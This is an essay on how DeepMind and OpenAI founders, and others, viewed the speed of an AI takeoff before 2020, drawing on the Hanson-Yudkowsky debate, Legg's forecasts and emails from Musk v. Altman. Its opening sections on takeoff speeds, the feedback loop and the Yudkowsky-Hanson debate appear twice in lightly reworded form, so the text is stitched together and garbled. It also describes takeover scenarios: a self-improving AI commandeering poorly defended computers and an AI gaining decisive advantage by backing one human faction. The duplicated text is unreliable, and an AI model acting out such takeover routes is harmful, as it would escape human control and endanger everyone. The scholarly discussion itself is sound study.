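# Fear of a fast AI takeoff in the private and early public writing of AI lab founders before 2020

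## What a fast takeoff means and how the founders' papers became public

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human abilities to AI that far exceeds them. Between 2008 and 2019, the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, along with several people who later founded, funded or joined Anthropic, wrote a good deal about how sudden that transition might be and who would hold power at the end of it. Some of this writing appeared at the time in blog posts and interviews. Much of the rest was in private emails that became public through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit Elon Musk brought against OpenAI in 2024.

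### Takeoff speeds

A takeoff begins at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The usual scale for its speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The researcher Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, that a takeoff's length affects which human responses are feasible. A legislature could respond to a takeoff that lasted decades but could not pass a law during one that lasted an afternoon.

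People have since used the terms more loosely. A "hard" or "fast" takeoff (the words are interchangeable) generally means one that takes anywhere from minutes to months. The test is whether anyone has time to notice a mistake and correct it. A "slow" takeoff takes years and has large visible effects before AI far exceeds people. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow in most of the later arguments.

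In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test that avoids having to measure a machine's intelligence. As the research group AI Impacts states it, the takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve rapid growth. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a poor version of a thing is easier to build than a good one. He reasoned that somebody would build a mediocre AGI before anybody built an excellent one, and that the mediocre one would already have transformed the economy. A weakness of the test is that AI's abilities can grow faster than economic output, since firms and regulators take time to put a new technology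 to use.

### The feedback loop

The idea of a sudden takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

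Bostrom turned the loop into an equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power (*O*), divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance (*R*):

dI/dt = O / R

If people supply all the effort at a constant rate and the problem stays equally hard, *O* and *R* are constant and intelligence grows linearly. If the machine does the research instead, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, so O = kI. With *R* still constant, dI/dt = (k/R)·I, and growth is exponential. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, growth is faster than exponential. But if difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = cI, the two increases cancel and growth is linear again.

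The loop alone does not determine how fast the machine improves. A machine that doubles its ability every two years needs twenty years to become a thousand times more capable, and one that doubles it every week needs ten weeks. Both are intelligence explosions in Good's sense, but only the second is a fast takeoff. Predicting a fast takeoff therefore requires an argument about the size of *k* and the behaviour of *R*.

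Bostrom expected *O* to rise once AI reached human level, because the field would attract more money and talent. It would rise again after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *R* might fall, because a project could buy more hardware, someone might find the last missing insight when everything else was ready, and a machine that could read might quickly absorb the contents of the internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that he could not rule out a slow one.

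Grace was not persuaded about the period before the crossover. She gave the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives sooner by a factor of 1.0005. This feedback loop stays weak until the product does most of the company's work. Another difficulty came up in the discussion under her summary. If reading the internet helps a machine, the machine would presumably have read it before reaching human level. Language models have since borne this out. They gained from training on much of the public web long before they could match people at most tasks.

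### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had the fullest argument over the loop on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for the sudden jump.

Yudkowsky's case began with the difference between a human researcher and a self-improving machine. Humans accumulate knowledge, but their brains stay the same. An AI that rewrites its own code changes the system making the improvements, much as reinvesting the interest on a bond produces a different growth curve from spending it. He thought this loop would either die out quickly, as improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or run away. Smooth growth between these extremes would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why they should.

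He also listed events that might set off the runaway. An AI improving itself slowly on a thousand processors could take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which behaves the same way as it grows until there is enough to sustain a chain reaction. Another possible trigger was the speed of computer hardware. A processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If somebody worked out how to make such hardware think well, high-grade thought would suddenly run at computer speed.

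Hanson, an economist, approached the question as if he were assessing a business plan. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, in secret, until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system and had the same idea of using tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his group never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

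He also had an answer to the point about diminishing returns. In an ordinary economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and without anyone tuning it, the total nearly always grows at a steady exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one. This seems to me the better of the two arguments about the shape of the curve, though it does nothing to rule out another jump.

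## What a fast takeoff means and how the founders' papers became public

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human abilities to AI that far exceeds them. Between 2008 and 2019, the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, along with several people who later founded, funded or joined Anthropic, wrote a good deal about how sudden that transition might be and who would hold power at the end of it. Some of this writing appeared at the time in blog posts and interviews. Much of the rest was in private emails that became public through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024.

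### Takeoff speeds

A takeoff begins at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The usual scale for its speed comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The researcher Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, that the length of a takeoff affects which human responses are feasible. For example, a legislature would have time to act during a slow takeoff but not during a fast one.

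People have since used these terms more loosely. A "hard" or "fast" takeoff (the words are interchangeable) generally means one that takes anywhere from minutes to months, and the test is whether anyone has time to notice and correct a mistake. A "slow" takeoff takes years and has large visible effects before AI far exceeds people. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow in most of the later arguments.

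In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require measuring a machine's intelligence. As the research group AI Impacts states it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. At 3% growth a year the world economy doubles in about 23 years, whereas doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a poor version of a thing is easier to build than a good one. He thought somebody would have a mediocre AGI before anybody had an excellent one, and that the mediocre one would already have transformed the economy. A weakness of the test is that AI's abilities can grow faster than economic output, since firms and regulators take time to put a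 new technology to use.

### The feedback loop

The idea that the takeoff might be sudden goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

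Bostrom turned the loop into an equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power (*O*), divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance (*R*):

dI/dt = O / R

If people supply all the effort at a constant rate and the problem stays equally hard, *O* and *R* are constant and intelligence grows linearly. If the machine does the research instead, effort rises in proportion to its ability (*O* = *kI*). With *R* still constant, d*I*/d*t* = (*k*/*R*)·*I*, so intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, growth is faster than exponential. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to ability (*R* = *cI*), the two effects cancel and growth is linear again.

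The loop does not determine how fast ability grows. A machine that doubles its ability every two years needs twenty years to become a thousand times more capable, while one that doubles it every week needs ten weeks. Both are intelligence explosions in Good's sense, but only the weekly doubling is a fast takeoff. Showing that a takeoff would be fast requires an argument about the size of *k* and the behaviour of *R*.

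Bostrom argued that *O* will rise once AI reaches human level, because the field will attract much more money and talent. It will rise again after what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *R* might fall because a project can buy more hardware, a last missing insight might arrive when everything else is ready, and a machine that can read may quickly absorb the internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he could not exclude a slow one.

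Grace was not persuaded, and much of her doubt concerned the period before the crossover. She gave the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives sooner by a factor of 1.0005. This feedback loop stays weak until the product does a large part of the company's work. The discussion under her summary raised another difficulty. If reading the internet helps a machine improve, it would presumably have done that reading before it reached human level. Language models have since borne this out. They took in much of the public web during training, long before they could match people at most tasks, and so used up that source of improvement early.

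### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had the fullest argument over the loop in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for the sudden jump.

Yudkowsky began his case by contrasting a human researcher with a self-improving machine. Humans accumulate knowledge without changing the brain that acquires it, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code changes the system that makes the improvements. The difference is like that between an investor who spends the interest on a bond and one who reinvests it. Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop would either die out quickly, as improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or accelerate rapidly. Smooth progress between these extremes would require returns to diminish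 at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why they should.

He also listed events that might set off the runaway. An AI improving itself slowly on a thousand processors could take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only when it is large enough. He also pointed to the speed of computers. A processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If somebody worked out how to think well on such hardware, high-quality thought would suddenly run at computer speed.

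Hanson approached the question like an investor reading a business plan. He imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to use a set of tools to improve those same tools in secret until it could emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade anyone that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system and had the same idea of using tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his group never seems to have become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

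He also had an answer on diminishing returns. In an ordinary economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate, even though nobody tunes it. This is the better argument about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't rule out another rare jump.

The two men also disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky, warning that he might have it wrong, summarised Hanson's view as a large population of specialised AIs that trade skills and knowledge, so that the whole economy speeds up together and many firms share the gains. Yudkowsky replied that the AI programs of the day could not trade in this way. Each project had its own architecture, and a clever change to one program was of no use to another, so improvements would stay in the system that made them. He also doubted that anyone could build a machine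 that did biology research, for example, at a human level but could not learn many other jobs. The leading systems of the 2020s support that last point, since they are single models that program, translate and do mathematics. His premise about incompatible designs has held up poorly, because most large labs build on one published architecture, the transformer, and pick up each other's methods quickly.

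Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that one AI would go from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week, a change Hanson put at sixty doublings of its capacity. Yudkowsky answered the next day that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The two-year version therefore depends on secrecy much more than the one-week version does. When they debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky described a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson allowed that this could happen and that somebody ought to work on it, but he thought it improbable.

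### When, how fast, and who

It helps to keep three questions apart, because the founders often ran them together.

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Someone may expect AGI within ten years, followed by thirty years of gradual improvement.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves once it reaches human-level ability. A person who thinks AGI is a century away can still believe that it will surpass all human ability within days of arriving.

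Control is the question of who ends up in charge. A government that owned every large computer could have sole control of advanced AI even after twenty years of gradual progress.

The speed of a takeoff affects how much control the leading lab can gain. Suppose two labs are on the same path, one of them three months ahead. If AI doubles in ability once a year, the leader's system is always about 19% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every week, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, and the leader's system is some 8,000 times more capable. This gives the leader a unilateral advantage, a lead large enough for one person, company or state to impose its will on the rest. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination.

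Whether 8,000 times is enough depends on how small the leader was at the start. Katja Grace (2014) led a discussion of this part of the book in *Superintelligence 7*, where one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano answered that even this gain would leave the team with a modest share of total output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

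A slow takeoff does not rule out domination. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this from historical analogy in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The reading group had already argued over the obvious example, the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Sceptics replied that smallpox and many local allies had helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo, who joined the thread years later, thought the allies strengthened the comparison, since an AI could also win by backing one human faction against another. The example suggests that a lead can be decisive without a sudden jump, but the Spanish lead over the Aztecs was enormous and had taken far longer than three months to build. In a slow takeoff, the leader needs something beyond a short head start, such as secrecy, control over the supply of computing power, or force.

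### The people

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who became a game designer and then a neuroscientist, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and has led it ever since. It has been part of Google since 2014. His co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic.

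Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was another early DeepMind investor. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. Sam Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator when he proposed the lab to Musk, and is now OpenAI's chief executive. Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead OpenAI's research. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, did much of the early hiring and is OpenAI's president.

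Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020 and then co-founded Anthropic, which he heads. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017, and later joined Anthropic.

### How the emails came out

Musk sued in a California state court at the end of February 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned a promise to run OpenAI as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI replied in March with a blog post that included some of Musk's old emails. He withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November his lawyers put a much larger batch of correspondence on the court record, and in December OpenAI published more in a second post. A reader then gathered the emails from both sides into one chronological page, *OpenAI Email Archives (from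 Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

More papers became public in January 2026, when the court unsealed documents from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each party must hand over documents to the other. These included extracts from Brockman's private journal. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April and ended on 18 May.

The nine jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI deliberated for two hours and found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) lists the questions the court would otherwise have had to decide: whether the founders' messages to one another had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and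 Brockman had broken it, and whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. No court has therefore ruled on what OpenAI's founding mission was or whether anyone betrayed it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge indicated that an appeal would be difficult because whether a claim was filed too late is a question of fact.

### What the papers can and cannot prove

Each side published what helped it. Musk's filing quoted him from September 2017 as wanting OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives fuller notes of the call, in which he asks in the same sentence how to move from a non-profit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with shareholders. OpenAI was right that the filing had trimmed the quotation, but its own extracts are also selective, with a bracketed gap in the middle of one journal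 entry and the company's commentary after each passage.

The lawyers were looking for evidence about a charitable promise, so they had little reason to look for remarks about takeoff speed. The remarks that surfaced did so mostly because they were in emails that also discussed money or control. If a founder seems never to have discussed a subject, the reason may be only that neither party had a use for it in the case.

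The largest gap in the archive is conversations. Altman first proposed an AI lab to Musk by email on 25 May 2015, and Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. The next message, dated 24 June, already contains a plan for the lab's governance. Whatever they said to each other in between is missing, and it may well have included their reasons. Black bars hide other material, including parts of an email Musk wrote in February 2016 about progress in AI, and the name of a correspondent who had warned him in January against giving AI away.

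Testimony at the trial might have filled some of these gaps, but the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, limited discussion of AI's dangers. Musk told the jury that the biggest risk was that AI kills everyone. The next morning, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "Issues of extinction are excluded," Rocket Drew reported for The Information. When one of Musk's lawyers protested that the risk was real, she replied that plenty of people might not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either, and that the court would not go into it. Both sides could still mention AGI, since the term is part of OpenAI's stated mission. But her ruling barred them from going into detail about its dangers, partly to spare the jury, The Information reported on the day of the closing arguments. The witnesses therefore had little opportunity to explain under oath what they had once meant by a hard takeoff.

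The limited testimony came late and from interested parties. Altman told the jury that he and his colleagues had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI. He may well have thought so in 2015, but he said it in 2026 as a defendant whose opponent had once sought that control. The emails are better evidence because they date from the time and were not written for the public, though the writers still had each other in mind. Musk had supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash by his own reckoning, which Brockman noted down in November 2017. People who write to their main donor tend to stress what the donor already fears, which in Musk's case was DeepMind. DeepMind was not a party to the case, so Hassabis appears in the published emails largely as a rival, described by people who were competing with him for staff.

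## DeepMind's founders on sudden self-improvement, 2008–2014

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Only Legg wrote much about takeoff before Google bought the company in 2014, in his doctoral thesis, on his blog Vetta Project and in interviews. Hassabis spoke publicly about how to build AGI but hardly at all about what would happen once it was built, and Suleyman said even less publicly about that.

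### Legg's thesis

Legg completed his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the University of Lugano in June 2008, a few months before Yudkowsky and Hanson's debate. Most of it concerns AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI learns to act optimally wherever a general agent can, but nobody can run it because it needs infinite computing power. Legg (2008) left the practical questions for the closing chapter: whether real machines could surpass people, how somebody might build one that did, and whether doing so was a good idea.

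His case that machines could surpass people rested on size and speed. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time drew 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. Wires on a chip carry signals about four million times faster than nerve fibres. He also made a crude estimate of the hardware needed to match a brain. About 10¹⁴ synapses, each active up to 100 times a second, give 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the fastest computer in 2008 reached 10¹⁵. He reckoned that even if the estimate was a hundred times too low, a big enough computer was only ten years away.

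Legg asserted a fast takeoff here in only a few lines, without arguing for it. He was sure that once somebody had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, people would build a much larger one "shortly thereafter", and he thought this would lead to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The first step is plausible because a working demonstration would attract money. But a larger machine would be much more intelligent only if ability kept growing with size, and Legg didn't estimate how fast it would grow.

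Legg quoted Lord Acton's line that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and added that a superintelligent machine would come close to having such power. He thought Acton a little too pessimistic, because power amplifies good intentions as well as bad ones. He did not say whether he meant the machine's intentions or its owner's. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, he was clearly thinking of the machine when he wrote that very little could stop a superintelligence "on a mission", except perhaps another superintelligence.

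The chapter's practical advice was to start preparing early. Legg argued that even a small chance of so large an event justified the work, and that ethical thinking usually lags behind technology. He pointed out that people had debated racial and gender equality for centuries and that much of the world still rejected both. These arguments would apply equally well to a takeoff that lasted twenty years.

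### The Halloween scenario

Legg described a more specific route to a sudden takeoff on 31 October 2009, in a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, wrote up the last slide. Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second), researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and be given access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, but nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

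The danger, as Wood put it, was that researchers would move almost human-level algorithms to these far larger machines and superintelligence "might suddenly come into being". This would not require self-improvement. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI taking over extra computers for itself, but in Legg's scenario researchers provide them.

Legg was roughly right to expect a supercomputer capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The first to pass that mark on the standard ranking did so in 2022. He was also right that no practical theory of safety would exist by then. The sudden jump didn't happen, because nobody had a near-human algorithm running on a desktop that could be moved to a bigger machine. Researchers needed very large computers to get anywhere near human performance, so ability and hardware grew together over several years.

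### The yearly forecasts

Each December Legg reviewed his AGI forecast on his blog. For ten years he had predicted 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) replaced that date with a probability distribution. He no longer expected computing power to be the obstacle and thought the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. On 31 December 2011 he kept the same forecast, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring anything as drastic as a nuclear war.

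A log-normal distribution suits a waiting time, which cannot be negative but may turn out very long. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, and the wait itself follows a lopsided curve that climbs quickly to a peak and then tails off slowly. If the bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's forecast made 2025 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but the small chance of a long wait pulled the mean to 2028. Counted from the end of 2011, those dates are 13 and 16 years away, which gives a log-normal distribution with μ ≈ 2.70 and σ ≈ 0.37. Its median is about 15 years, so the forecast implies a 50% chance of AGI by about 2027 and only about a 4% chance that it arrives after 2040.

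Readers of Legg's 2009 post objected to his confidence. He had given a 90% range of 2018 to 2036 for human-level AI, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, asked how he could be so sure when other experts disagreed. Shulman said the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, for one, disagreed strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, referring to Tenenbaum. Even AGI enthusiasts expected a longer wait. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of AI passing a Turing test (being taken for a person in conversation). Legg himself gave a wider range in a 2011 interview, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His 2009 forecast had reached 90% around 2036.

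Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* records Legg repeating the same date in December 2025, when he thought a minimal form of AGI was probably about two years away. In Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis recalls that the founders expected the work to take around twenty years from 2010, and he thinks they are "pretty much on track". Language models have since passed versions of the Turing test, well before the survey's median date, so Legg's early forecast has done better than most from that time.

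In the same December 2011 post, he also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would arrive within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. The closest match is probably Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. DeepMind released it in 2022, a little over two years later than he predicted.

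These forecasts all give timelines but no takeoff speed. The closest Legg came to giving one was in an undated conversation with Jonathan Despres, reported in *Interview with Shane Legg*. Legg expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s and things to get "really crazy" at some point after that, between 2025 and 2040. That range is consistent with a takeoff as short as a week or as long as fifteen years.

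### Hours, days or five years

Legg made his clearest statement on takeoff speed in a 2011 email interview with someone surveying experts about AI risk. The interviewer asked how likely a human-level AI, running at human speed with a fast internet connection, was to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, within days, or in under five years.

Legg gave no probabilities. He objected that "human level" was vague, since any machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others, and it mattered a great deal which things those were. He said that the people who understood the system would probably scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine was likely to improve itself only after that. He did not know how fast this self-improvement would go: "Could be very fast, could be impossible". He said that even a theoretically optimal algorithm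 might get strongly diminishing returns in intelligence from additional compute.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, runaway self-improvement begins when a machine becomes good enough to do its own research, and people may no longer be involved by then. In Legg's, people take the system past human level themselves. Buying hardware and running a large training job takes weeks or months, so they can test the system at each size and decide whether to continue. A team would therefore have chosen to build the first superhuman AI, but this is reassuring only if the team is prepared to stop.

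Diminishing returns could also have prevented the Halloween scenario. If a machine's ability is proportional to its computing power, moving from a petaflop desktop to a supercomputer of 10¹⁸ operations a second makes it a thousand times more capable. If ability instead rises with the logarithm of computing power, the same move takes it from 15 units to 18, a gain of 20%. Bostrom calls this kind of slowdown rising recalcitrance. Language models have since shown roughly logarithmic returns in how well they predict text, since each further drop in error takes a multiple of the previous compute. But a small drop in error can greatly increase what a model can do, so Legg's uncertainty was reasonable and partly remains.

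He still put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the number one risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because abstract analysis of an AGI's safety would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of how it would work. He thought awareness of the risks was too low, but feared that as it rose, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

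The interviewer also asked Legg what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and apply its understanding of one game to another. DeepMind got part of the way in 2013, when its researchers used one algorithm to learn several Atari games from screen pixels, but they trained a separate network for each game, so learning did not transfer between games.

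### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis's best-known appearance from this period was at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 14 August 2010. According to an article carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he began to say he would talk about approaches to building something, hesitated, and then said "AGI".

He had explained the talk in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), published two days before. He planned to find the algorithms the brain uses and run them on silicon, without copying its wiring. One gap he wanted to fill was how to get from perceptions to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is. He thought simulating the brain in detail would take at least fifty years to produce AGI. The interview contains nothing about takeoff, danger or who would control the result.

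Hassabis may still have had a view. He was a neuroscientist talking about neuroscience, and Legg remarked around this time that most AGI researchers he knew kept the word out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. Hassabis had also met Legg at a lecture on AI safety.

Better evidence comes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes a passage that places Hassabis outside "the Singularity crowd" but says he shared its assumption that a "singleton", a single dominant AI project, offered the best chance of safety. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence, something like the wartime Manhattan Project. The passage is a biographer's summary of occasional talk, not a document from 2010. It concerns control and doesn't indicate whether Hassabis expected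 the takeoff to last days or decades.

There is no known statement by Suleyman on takeoff speed from these years. During the sale to Google, he pressed harder than the other founders for a board to oversee ethics and safety.

### The terms of the sale to Google

DeepMind sold itself mainly because it needed money for computers. The investor Peter Thiel had backed it in 2010 but declined to invest more in late 2012, and Hassabis resented the time he spent on fundraising. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down, by Mallaby's account, because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also tried to buy the company. Hassabis chose Google largely because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

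The founders made safety a formal condition of the sale to Google. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives two terms: Google would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons, and an independent committee would oversee the deployment of any AGI. These terms are known from later accounts, and the contract does not appear to be public. It is therefore unclear, among other things, who could appoint the committee's members and whether the committee could overrule Google.

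Both terms deal with who controls AGI and what they use it for, but neither slows the technology down. The committee's members would also need time to learn that DeepMind had built an AGI, study it and reach a decision before anyone deployed it. They could do this in a takeoff lasting years, and perhaps in one lasting months, but a takeoff of a few hours would be over before they met.

Neither term lasted well. DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, with guests including Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Both then backed OpenAI, a direct competitor, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. There is no public record of the board deciding anything. Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has slipped from the original commitment on weapons. In February 2025 Google removed from its public principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the announcement.

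### The case for one careful leader

The argument for having a single leading lab is that competitors cut corners, because a lab with rivals close behind can't stop to make its system safe. A lab with a twelve-month lead could pause for eight months of safety work and still finish four months ahead.

A four-month lead helps little in a slow takeoff, because a less careful lab releases its own system four months later and the leader's pause has done nothing to make that system safe. In a fast takeoff, four months may be enough for the leader to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The plan therefore seems to need a fast takeoff, and it needs the leader to end up with a unilateral advantage. Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt then applies to the lab as much as to the AI.

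But a fast takeoff also makes the pause harder to time. The leader must recognise that its system is nearly dangerous while there are still eight months to spare. If AI went from unremarkable to superhuman in a week, the safety work would have to be finished before anyone knew what kind of system it was for, and Legg had called that sort of analysis shaky. So the plan works best if progress is slow and visible up to about human level and very fast afterwards. Legg guessed that people would do the first round of scaling, which fits this pattern if the second stage is fast, but he did not claim to know that it would be.

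In a blog post written before DeepMind existed, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg criticised the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, for seeming to believe that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought that betting on "one horse", and a highly constrained one, would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would fund several teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general safety ideas in the background until one team began to make serious progress, then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

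This arrangement resembles Hassabis's secluded centre because one parent organisation still owns the result and decides when to stop, even though the teams compete over designs. It also relies on the same warning period, since the serious safety work begins only when success is in sight. It does not address rivals outside the organisation. Once Musk and Hoffman had backed OpenAI, DeepMind could no longer decide for the whole field when to pause.

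## Tallinn, Karnofsky and Amodei argue about hard takeoff, 2011

In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, spoke by phone with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei about whether a hard takeoff was likely and whether anyone could usefully prepare for one. Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, and Amodei was a physicist who studied the brain. Tallinn and Karnofsky continued the argument by email for six weeks, without Amodei.

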